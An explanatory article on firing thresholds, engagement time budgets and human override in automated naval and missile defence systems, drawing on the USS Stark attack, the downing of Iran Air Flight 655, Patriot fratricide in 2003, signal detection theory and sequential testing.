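# Automatic engagement thresholds and human override in time-critical defensive systems

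## The firing decision and the time available for it

Some defensive systems have to act within seconds of the first sign of danger. Examples include naval guns that shoot at incoming missiles, ground batteries that intercept ballistic missiles, and cars that brake before the driver does. In each, sensors collect evidence and a computer compares it with a threshold (the strength of evidence at which the system acts or recommends action). A person may still be able to stop what follows. Designers and commanders set the threshold and the person's role in advance because an attack leaves no time to debate them. They try to avoid both missed threats (failing to act against a real threat in time) and false engagements (acting against something that is not a threat).

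The U.S. Navy made both errors in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling in international waters. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The frigate carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at missiles without an order, but the gun stayed in stand-by throughout the attack and the crew never fired a weapon, according to the redacted investigation report (U.S. Navy, 2018). In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard, for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

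### Eleven minutes aboard USS Stark

An American radar aircraft had warned the Stark about the Mirage an hour before the attack. The ship's own radar picked it up at 20:58, about 70 miles out. At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence from its combat information centre, told him to wait. Two minutes later the Mirage, 32.5 nautical miles (60 km) away, turned towards the ship, but nobody in the centre noticed.

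The first missile left the aircraft at 21:07, from 22.5 nautical miles (42 km) away according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. In the same minute, the tactical action officer saw the turn and sent for the captain, who had gone to his cabin some ten minutes earlier, but no one answered a call to the cabin. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and not come back. An ensign went to take over the weapons control console, which no one was operating, and had to ask the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, to get out of the chair. At 21:08 the crew radioed two warnings to the Mirage while its pilot fired again. The missiles struck at 21:09, some 20 to 30 seconds apart.

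The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in a manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He also said that he had no time to switch it over (Los Angeles Times, *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). The Navy's investigators reported that the gun was in stand-by, not manual. Brindel's precaution against a false engagement left the ship open to a missed threat. Similarly, the operator of the console that detects enemy radar had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily.

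The Naval Institute judges that the gun might have countered both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship. But automatic fire might still not have saved the ship, because the gun had intermittently failed one of its operating tests and the crew had not fired it for practice since 22 March.

### The engagement sequence

An engagement runs from the decision to fire at a target until the shot hits, misses or is aborted. Several steps come before that decision. In *The shield of the fleet*, a U.S. Navy account of the Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, Watermolen (2025) names four stages: detection, tracking, engagement and firing. Aegis compresses them "into seconds", according to Watermolen, who gives no figure for each stage. A finer division has seven steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and assess.

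A radar can detect an object only if it has a clear line of sight and the echo stands out from the sea and the weather. Because one echo is not enough to shoot at, the computer waits for several that fit a single moving object before it opens a track, its running record of the object's position, speed and course. A radar that turns once every four seconds needs eight seconds to collect three echoes, but one with a fixed antenna and an electronically steered beam can look again much sooner.

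Classification means deciding what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. A computer can do this almost at once from speed, height and path, though a short or ragged track gives it little data. Identification means deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The quickest aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies in a fraction of a second. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, so crews also use flight plans, intelligence and voice radio, which is slow. Standing orders in the Gulf in 1987 required ships to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, and to keep asking until they received a satisfactory answer or a warning was due.

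The decision to fire depends on rules of engagement, which define what a commander may treat as an attack or the imminent threat of one. The Stark's crew lost time at this stage. By about 21:04 they had correctly reported the track as an Iraqi F-1 fighter, so they had classified and identified the aircraft with five minutes left. They still had to judge the pilot's intention. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships, and the officers on watch assumed that this aircraft would also fly past.

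To fire, the crew needs a weapon that is switched on, loaded and able to point at the target, and they can prepare it during the earlier steps. Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz. Its crew asked for identification at 39 miles and, while they waited for a reply, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. In the last step, assessment, the crew uses the sensors again to check whether the target is gone. This also takes seconds, and it is useful only if enough time remains for a second shot.

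### A worked time budget

Against a missile that flies just above the sea, the clock starts when the missile comes over the horizon. From a height *h*, the line of sight touches the Earth's surface at a distance of √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius one third larger than the true one, about 8,500 km. For a radar and a target that are both above the surface, the two distances add up:

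distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in metres.

A radar 15 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 25 km away. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 84 seconds. At 800 m/s it takes a little over 31 seconds.

Only part of this time is available for the decision. Suppose that the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm a track, that the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 km away, and that the interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly those 3 km. These are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic and do not describe any real ship.

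| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From horizon to ship | 83.9 | 31.5 |
| Last 3 km, too late for an intercept | −10.0 | −3.8 |
| Confirming the track | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Left to classify, identify and decide | 58.9 | 12.7 |

The faster missile is less than three times as fast as the slower one, but it leaves little more than a fifth of the time because the fixed delays stay the same. In the Gulf in 1987, ships had to send a request for identity that is about forty words long with the figures filled in. Reading it aloud takes about 15 seconds, longer than the 12.7 seconds the faster missile leaves to classify it, identify it and decide whether to fire.

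The table also allows for only one shot. If the crew wants 5 seconds to assess the first shot and then time for a second, the first interceptor has to leave the ship earlier and meet the missile farther out. Against the slower missile, this cuts the decision time from 59 seconds to about 44. Under the same assumptions, the crew would have to launch against the faster missile before it came over the horizon.

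More time has to come mainly from detecting missiles farther away. The U.S. Congressional Budget Office (CBO), as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Costs of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021), found that a radar's range against cruise missiles depends mainly on its altitude, and one option it studied was a radar at least 700 feet (213 m) up. At 700 feet, the formula gives a horizon of 69 km, which allows 231 seconds against the slower missile and 87 against the faster. No ship has a mast that tall, but a ship can use reports from aircraft, as the Stark did.

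A ballistic missile comes down from high above the horizon, so its speed limits the time a ship has to respond. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a CBS broadcast of February 2024 about American destroyers under fire from Yemen. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said the Houthis' anti-ship ballistic missiles travel at about five times the speed of sound. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said that his ship detects them one to two minutes out and that he then has 9 to 15 seconds to decide. Other steps presumably take up most of the remaining time. These figures are spoken estimates rather than measurements, though Smith's ship was doing this work at the time.

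### Authorising a shot and vetoing one

The operator's role in those seconds depends on the system's mode. In manual engagement, the system fires only on an operator's order, even if the computer detects, classifies and recommends. In automatic mode, it fires when its conditions are met unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) makes the same distinction for Patriot, the U.S. Army's air and missile defence system, where manual engagement is called semi-automatic mode. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

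Manual and automatic engagement differ in what happens when the operator is absent, confused or too slow to act. In manual engagement a threat is missed, whereas in automatic mode a false engagement goes ahead. The Stark's gun could not fire unless somebody acted, and nobody was at the console.

An override is a person's action that stops, prevents or reverses what the system is doing or about to do. The override window is the time between the first sign that the system will act and the last moment a person can stop it. With a gun, the window for preventing a shot closes when the first round leaves the barrel. With a missile, it can stay open after launch. Patriot's operators, for example, can abort an interceptor in flight.

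The override window differs from the 59 seconds in the last row of the table. A computer that fires as soon as its conditions are met may use only two or three of those seconds, which leaves the operator only that long to override it, plus whatever time the interceptor's flight allows. A designer could lengthen the window by making the computer hold its fire until the last useful moment, but this would give up the second shot.

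People still have a part in the decision when a system is in automatic mode, because whoever switches it on approves in advance every shot that meets the conditions, including shots at objects nobody has seen yet. Brindel made this kind of decision about the Phalanx before the Mirage appeared.

### Why designers turned to automatic fire

The case for automatic engagement was strongest against ballistic missiles. Hawley, who is otherwise wary of automation, writes that the details of engaging one are "too complex and time-limited" for direct human participation. Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, dates from the early 1970s and ran with almost no human involvement once authorised to engage. It was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-autonomy was reasonable for Safeguard because the tolerance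 for risk in such a war would have been very high.

There is also less time for each decision when several missiles arrive together. Suppose each decision takes one officer 10 seconds and several missiles cross the horizon at once. The officer can deal with five of the slower missiles in the time available, but only one of the faster ones. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense*, a study of how to protect American territory, warns more generally that an attacker could overwhelm the defences of one place by launching many missiles at it, and that any delay in positive identification would seriously weaken those defences.

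Most of the Red Sea fighting was different. Defense One (2025) reported Cooper's count of 170 attacks on U.S. warships in 15 months. Task & Purpose described a ten-hour period in which the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles, an average of one every 43 minutes. Unless they arrived close together, the crew could decide on each one separately, and the harder task was staying alert between them.

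How much of the firing decision people must hand over to the system is still in dispute. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*, Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, says that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He expects crews to use "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless someone vetoes it. But Lockheed Martin builds Aegis, and in the same interview he said that crews choose the degree of autonomy according to how far they trust the system. Smith's account of the Mason is evidence against the strong form of his claim, because a practised captain was still deciding whether to fire at ballistic missiles, although the system did nearly everything before and after that decision.

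Automatic fire also spread beyond the conditions that had justified it. One of Patriot's engineers told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes than Safeguard, in airspace it shares with friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley writes that the potential for classification and identification mistakes is considerably greater there.

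## Setting the threshold from costs, base rates and time

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how much time is left to gather evidence, and the base rate, which is the share of real threats among everything the system observes. A threshold that suited Safeguard could therefore be wrong for Patriot. The arithmetic that combines the three factors can be done by hand. Unless a source is named, the inputs below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

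### Two errors and one threshold

Signal detection theory starts from two overlapping distributions. Suppose a computer reduces the data on each track to a single score, which is higher the more the track resembles a missile. Aircraft fly in different ways and radar measurements are noisy, so the scores of non-threats spread out in a bell curve. Suppose this curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of threats form a second curve of the same width around 3. Some aircraft then score higher than some missiles, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

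| Threshold | Threats missed | Non-threats flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, designers have to separate the curves, for example with a better radar or a second kind of sensor. If their centres were 5 standard deviations apart instead of 3, a threshold halfway between them would miss only 0.6% of threats and flag 0.6% of non-threats.

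The theory also includes a measure of how strongly a score indicates a threat, the likelihood ratio, which is the score's frequency among threats divided by its frequency among non-threats. In the example, the ratio is 1 at a score of 1.5, where the curves cross, and about 20 at a score of 2.5. Multiplying the odds of a threat before the measurement by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A score of 2.5 therefore turns odds of 1 to 100 into about 1 to 5.

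### When firing costs less than waiting

Let *p* be the probability that a track is a threat. *F* is the expected harm from firing at a non-threat, which is the harm if the shot hits multiplied by the chance that it does. *M* is the harm from being hit. A real threat gets through with probability *a* if the crew hold their fire now, and with the lower probability *b* if they fire now. The crew may still fire later, so *a* takes account of later shots. Firing now therefore reduces a real threat's chance of getting through by *K* = *a* − *b*.

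Expected cost of firing now: (1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × *b* × *M*

Expected cost of holding fire now: *p* × *a* × *M*

Firing costs less when (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *K* × *M*. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

fire when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *K* × *M*)

The rule ignores the price of the interceptor and the chance that the crew will need it later, which matters when stocks are low.

The threshold is high for a ship's crew watching an unidentified aircraft that may be an airliner. Suppose an airliner would have 300 people aboard and a missile would bring it down four times in five. Counting only lives, *F* is 240. Let *M* be 37, the number killed on the Stark. If the crew can wait and still have almost as good a shot later, *K* is perhaps 0.1, and the threshold is 240 / 243.7, or 98.5%. If this is their last useful chance and *K* is 0.8, the threshold falls to 89%. Once a shot can no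 longer help, *K* is zero and the threshold is 100%.

The threshold is very low for a ship's gun when a fast object is a few seconds away, just above the waves, in an otherwise empty sea. If the object is not a threat, it is probably a false echo. Suppose that one in a hundred bursts fired at false echoes kills five people on an unnoticed vessel or aircraft, so that *F* is 0.05. With *M* at 37 and *K* at 0.7, the threshold is 0.19%, or about one in 500, so a crew following the rule would fire even at an object that was almost certainly harmless.

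The same rule applies to steps short of firing. The 330 Iraqi flights that had not attacked American warships before the attack on the Stark are still compatible with a true attack rate of nearly 1%. That rate is far too low to justify shooting down an aircraft, but it was ample reason to man the weapons console and turn the ship, because doing so would have done almost no harm if the aircraft flew past.

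### The base rate in Iraq, 2003

When threats are rare, even a very accurate classifier is unreliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. It gave the ratio as 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy missile (about 4,560 before rounding).

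A classifier that catches 99.9% of missiles and wrongly flags 0.1% of aircraft would raise 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones over the whole war. About one in five of its alarms would be correct (18%, or 20% with the board's rounded ratio). If one track in ten were a missile, as might happen in a heavy attack, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

Counting each sortie once understates how many chances the classifier had to make an error. Coalition forces had about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, and the board estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of 0.1% per observation would have produced thousands of false alarms. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, so the real rate must have been far lower, perhaps one or two in a million. Even so, two of the eleven engagements in the board's summary,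 also 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

Whether an 18% chance is enough to fire on depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose each aircraft carries a crew of two, so *F* is 1.6, each missile would kill 30 people, and *K* is 0.8. The threshold is then 6%, so the rule favours firing on every alarm. Over the war, this would save about 216 lives on the ground and kill about 66 aircrew in 33 aircraft shot down by their own side. The calculation leaves out how commanders would respond to these losses. They would presumably ground the aircraft or switch off the batteries long before losing 33 aircraft.

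### Waiting for another look

A crew in doubt can often wait for the radar to look again. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on testing ammunition during the Second World War, found an efficient way to decide when to stop looking. In the test set out by Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive observations and stops when the product crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of misses, the boundaries are:

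upper, declare a threat: (1 − β) / α

lower, dismiss the track: β / (1 − α)

Suppose each radar look reads "missile-like" for 80% of threats and 20% of non-threats. A positive look multiplies the odds of a threat by 4, and a negative one divides them by 4. With α at 0.1% and β at 1%, the upper boundary is 990 and the lower about 1/100. Five more positive looks than negative ones give a ratio of 1,024, which crosses the upper boundary, while four more negative looks than positive ones cross the lower. A real threat reaches a boundary after 8.3 looks on average, and a non-threat after 6.7. If the number of looks had to be fixed in advance, staying within the same error limits would take 18.

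Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) studies a version with continuous observation and shows that, when the two error limits are equal, the test cuts the average number of observations by between 36% and 75%. The saving is 51% for a test that is right 95% of the time and 64% for one that is right 99.9% of the time. When the limits are very small and unequal, the saving can almost disappear for whichever hypothesis takes longer to settle. Air defence may well need unequal limits, so a designer cannot assume a large saving.

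Wald's boundaries do not include the base rate. *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Srivastava, Plarre and Bullo, 2009) includes it by starting the running total at the prior odds instead of at 1. If those odds are 4,000 to 1 against a threat, a lead of six positive looks over negative ones only brings them to about even. Reaching 99% certainty takes a lead of ten, which a real missile would produce after about 17 looks on average.

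A missile may not leave time for 17 looks. As *New Sequential Methods for Detecting Portscanners* (2012), a paper on computer security, points out, Wald's test has no fixed maximum number of observations, so a decision can take unacceptably long. Suppose the radar in the example looks once a second and the crew must decide after 12 looks, which is nearly all of the 12.7 seconds that the faster missile left in the time budget above. By then the original boundaries, without the base rate, have settled most tracks, but 14% of threats and 6% of non-threats are still undecided. The result depends on what the crew do with these:

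| Treatment of undecided tracks at the deadline | Threats missed | Non-threats engaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire on all of them | 14.2% | 0.1% |
| Fire if positive looks lead by two or more | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Fire on all of them | 0.4% | 5.7% |

The middle option lowers the firing boundary from a lead of five to a lead of two at the last moment. A better policy would lower it gradually. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu proved that for a wide class of deadlines, the two boundaries should move towards each other over time until they meet. In their simulations, the boundaries had to close in earlier when the observer was less certain of the deadline's timing.

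The proof assumes that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a wrong decision. If it is smaller, the range in which it is better to keep looking can widen with time. This matters in air defence because running out of time amounts to holding fire, which is disastrous if the track is a missile but harmless if it is an airliner. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025), which studies a random deadline under more general assumptions, also found that the boundary need not move steadily in one direction.

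Looking until the last moment can be the best policy. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that, with a hard deadline, normally distributed measurements and no reward for speed, the best test never declares a detection early, so it is the same as a test with a fixed number of looks. But a ship's crew usually gains from speed, because an early first shot leaves time for a second.

### Repeated looks that share a fault

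All these calculations assume that each look is independent of the others, given what the object actually is. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives a formula for the probability that a target is present after any number of positive and negative looks. In the Patriot example, a second, independent alarm on the same track raises the probability of a missile from 18% to 99.5%. But if the software flags an aircraft because of the way it is descending, it will probably flag it again a second later, and the probability stays near 18%.

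Repeating an unanswered IFF question may add little evidence. Suppose that a hostile aircraft never replies and that 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply to a given question, half because of a momentary failure and half because their transponders are broken for the whole flight. The first silence multiplies the odds of a threat by 100. A second would multiply them by another 100 if the silences were independent. But 0.5% of friendly aircraft never answer, so repeated silences can't multiply the original odds by more than 200. At the 2003 base rate, even a hundred unanswered questions would leave the probability of a threat at about 4%.

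Engineers can make looks more independent by changing something between them. *Time Allocation of a Set of Radars in a Multitarget Environment* (2009) describes a radar that does this by transmitting on a different frequency at each look. This helps with noise, but not with a broken transponder or a wrong database entry. For those faults, a crew needs another kind of evidence, such as a flight plan or a report from another unit.

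### Choosing between the operator and the machine

Expected costs can also help decide whether a person or an automatic system should act. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a criterion for this choice based on the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The paper is about detecting equipment faults, but the same comparison works for threats.

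Suppose a machine misses 0.1% of missiles and fires at 0.1% of aircraft, while an operator with only a few seconds to decide misses 20% of missiles and fires at 0.01% of aircraft. At the 2003 ratio of aircraft to missiles, handing the decision to the machine avoids about 0.2 missed missiles and adds about 4.1 false engagements per incoming missile. The machine is the better choice only if a missed missile does more than about 21 times as much harm as a false engagement. In an attack where one track in ten is a missile, the machine is better even if a missed missile does only a twentieth as much harm. The Defense Science Board similarly judged, without a formula, that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions of 2003.

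Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, added the effect of time. His example is an engine failure during an aircraft's take-off run. The pilot should abort below a speed called V1, but at or above V1 should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

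Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each decision, given that an alert has sounded. He found that the pilot should have authority far below V1, and that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Speed matters because a pilot who takes an extra second at low speed can still stop on the runway, but the same delay near V1 can turn a correct decision to abort into an overrun.

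Wrong decisions to abort are dangerous. A U.S. Federal Aviation Administration training guide, cited in AIN's *NBAA Convention News* (2015), reviewed about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of the aborted take-offs ended in a fatal accident or serious damage. Only 21% of the 97 involved engine failure.

The standard message, "Engine failure", calls for opposite actions before and after V1, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki's analysis showed that a pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display gave direct advice, "Go" or "Abort". When he and two colleagues tested this in an experiment, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

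His result conflicts with the principle, common in aviation, that a human operator must always have final authority. Inagaki answers that people are least able to supervise an aid when they most need its help. His argument applies to a missile defence in the last seconds before impact, where an operator's hesitation is also dangerous. But the parallel is incomplete, because a flight crew calculate V1 before take-off from data such as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length, whereas a ship's crew have to estimate their deadline from a track that may be wrong. Near V1, the computer also has to assess only its own aircraft's engine, while a missile defence has to identify an unknown object.

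### Disputed costs, uncertain probabilities and an adversary

All the calculations so far need numbers that nobody can measure well. The cost rule requires weighing sailors' lives against airline passengers' lives, and people disagree about how to do that. With lives counted equally, the threshold for the possible airliner was 89% at the last useful moment. A commander who counted each member of the crew as ten passengers would fire at 45%. One could equally argue for the opposite weighting, since sailors accept risks in war that passengers do not. The rule cannot determine which weighting is right, and it leaves out consequences that are hard to count, such as a wider war or the loss of an ally's trust.

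The probabilities are uncertain too. The Defense Science Board could calculate its ratio of 4,000 to 1 only after the war. On the first night, a crew that expected a mass attack might reasonably have believed that one track in ten was a missile. Given that belief, an alarm from the classifier would mean a 99% chance of a missile, compared with 18% under the Board's ratio. Error rates for people are at least as hard to obtain. Inagaki quotes a later remark by Sheridan that the data needed to compare people and machines in a particular setting are "mostly unavailable".

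Unlike a false echo, an attacker can adapt when a crew moves the threshold. An attacker who knows what the crew hesitates to shoot at has a reason to resemble it, which makes threats harder to distinguish from non-threats. One who wants the crew to waste interceptors has a reason to cause false alarms. Error rates measured on a test range may therefore not hold in war, and the base rate depends on the attacker's decisions. An attacker can also make a false engagement more harmful by operating close to civilian traffic.

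How much these uncertainties matter depends on where the threshold lies. In the example of the gun and the false echo, making *F* ten times larger raises the threshold only from 0.2% to 1.9%, and a crew that is 30% sure of a threat would fire in either case. When the costs are nearly balanced, the same change raises the threshold from 50% to 91%. A designer who varies the inputs over their plausible range can at least identify which decisions stay the same.

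Defenders of the calculation can also reply that anyone who sets a threshold is weighing the costs, even without stating them. Any threshold *t* implies that *F* is *t* / (1 − *t*) times *K* × *M*, the expected loss that firing would prevent. A crew that fires only when 90% sure is treating a false engagement as nine times as bad as that loss. Brindel made such a judgement, without ever putting a number on it, when he kept the Phalanx out of automatic mode.

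This reply is sound, but the implied ratio is not always easy to work out. If a battery fired on every alarm from the classifier in the 2003 example, that would imply that its commanders considered the loss from a missile at least 4.6 times as bad as a false engagement. In a heavy attack, on the same setting, firing on every alarm would make sense even to someone who considered a false engagement 100 times as bad as that loss. As the base rate fell, keeping the same setting would therefore imply a very different view of what a friendly aircraft is worth, even though the commanders had changed nothing.

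## How aircraft and missiles are misidentified

The error rates in the calculations above combine mistakes with different causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Crews identify an object from its IFF replies, its speed and path, the airspace it flies through and reports from other units. In 1988 all four misled the crew of the Vincennes within about seven minutes.

### What an IFF reply proves

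IFF interrogates aircraft in several modes. In the older modes, a transponder replies with a short numeric code. Mode 2 is for military aircraft. Mode 3 is for both military and civil aircraft and uses a code that air traffic control assigns. Mode C adds the altitude. Anyone with a suitable transponder can send these codes. The enclosures to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) include a message about an Iranian aircraft that mimicked American ones.

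Mode 4 made replies much harder to fake. It uses an encrypted signal that only a transponder loaded with the current key can answer, so a valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply does not show that an aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an old key, or part of the aircraft may block its antenna. Allied aircraft may not have the equipment, and airliners cannot reply in Mode 4. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 performed very poorly in Iraq in 2003, and that training exercises had already shown the same weakness.

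Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, has stronger encryption and can add the aircraft's position and an individual number, which helps match a reply to the right track. Just before firing, a crew can also send a special interrogation that a Mode 5 transponder answers even if the pilot has left it in standby. These changes reduce the number of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. But an aircraft without working Mode 5 equipment remains unknown, and most civil aircraft will never have it.

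Replies in the older modes are ambiguous too. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 sent no code in any mode all day. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that an attacker could just as easily send a Mode 3 code to disguise itself. A crew that receives a civil code therefore cannot be sure it comes from an airliner.

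### Speed, path and corridors

A ballistic missile's speed and height set it apart from most aircraft, but a fighter often flies at speeds and heights similar to an airliner's. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, Iranian F-14 fighters flew at 250 knots when climbing to their patrol stations, 350 to 400 knots on patrol and 500 to 550 knots when intercepting another aircraft. Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing at about 380 knots when the Vincennes fired, which fitted an F-14 on patrol. Crowe considered its altitude consistent with either a fighter or an airliner. Flight 655 was an Airbus A300, which is far larger than a fighter, but the ship's radar operators could not judge its size.

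Air forces also use safe-return corridors. A pilot coming back from a mission follows an agreed route at an agreed height and speed, and the defenders hold their fire. This works only if the pilot and the defenders both have the current plan. A pilot with a damaged aircraft or little fuel may have to leave the corridor, and an enemy may follow friendly aircraft into it.

An aircraft's presence in a civil airway is also weak evidence that it is harmless. Crowe noted that airways covered more than half of the Persian Gulf. If airliners always stay inside an airway and an attacker is equally likely to fly anywhere over the Gulf, finding an aircraft in an airway reduces the odds that it is a threat by less than half. The evidence is even weaker if attackers prefer airways because they offer cover, as Crowe thought likely.

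### Matching tracks from several radars

Ships, aircraft and ground batteries share tracks and identifications over data links. Before a crew can use this shared data, computers must determine which tracks from different radars belong to the same object.

Two radars never give exactly the same position. If their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ along one direction, the difference between them has a standard deviation of:

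√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If each radar has a position error of 0.5 km, the combined error is 0.71 km. If the computer joins two tracks when they are within three times that distance, or 2.1 km, it will join nearly all pairs that belong together, but may also join the tracks of two aircraft flying close to each other. An alignment error causes the opposite problem. If one radar's north reference is off by 2 degrees, an aircraft 100 km away appears 3.5 km from its true position. The computer then shows two tracks for one aircraft, and an IFF reply may be attached to only one of them.

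A data link can also make one report look like two if a crew treats its own ship's track, displayed on another unit, as confirmation. An American E-2C radar aircraft joined the Vincennes's link two minutes after Flight 655 took off. It received the airliner's track over the link, but its own sensors never detected the airliner.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | What goes wrong | Evidence that could correct it |
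| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | A friendly aircraft does not answer an IFF question | A flight plan, a voice call or a question from another unit |
| Wrong class | The computer or crew mistakes one kind of object for another | A longer track or a different type of sensor |
| False track | Interference or poor matching creates a track with no object behind it | A separate radar that looks at the same place |
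| Data on the wrong track | A genuine code, speed or label belongs to another object | A new measurement at the position of the track itself |

These failures can combine. In 2003, Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile, and its IFF did not correct the mistake. False missile tracks preceded the loss of an American F/A-18 the same year. Poor preparation adds to the danger. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found this after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, and cites rushed training and failed equipment.

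### Iran Air Flight 655

After the Stark's crew missed a threat, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement stressing that they could respond to a threat before being shot at. By July 1988 they also had intelligence of a possible Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. It had opened fire at 06:43 UTC, four minutes before Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. U.S. Department of Defense investigators reconstructed the seven minutes after takeoff from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

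| Time (UTC) | Distance | Altitude | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | The ship's radar detects the airliner |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The crew radios its first warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
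| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Crew members report a descent |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |

Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds after he turned the key. They hit the airliner 21 seconds later, 8 miles from the ship and at an altitude of 13,500 feet.

Standing guidance told crews to mark every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the airliner this label as it reached the water. General George Crist, the regional commander, later ordered a correction to the guidance. The crew checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* attributes this partly to the darkness in the combat information centre, the time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's 27-minute delay in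 departing.

The airliner was labelled an F-14 because an IFF code was matched to the wrong radar track. The identification supervisor had initially set his equipment to accept replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas. This setting, called a range gate, had to be moved by hand and did not follow the airliner as it flew towards the ship. When his display showed Mode 2 code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, he reported a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by the atmospheric conditions that day, though the investigators could not confirm this.

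The ship's main computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, recorded only the airliner's correct civil code, 6760. The tactical information coordinator sent a new IFF query after the report and received only a Mode 3 reply. But within a minute the crew had labeled the aircraft an F-14 on a large screen and passed the label to other ships. The commander in the Gulf approved the plan to engage on condition that the Vincennes warned the aircraft first, but he had no time to verify the identification.

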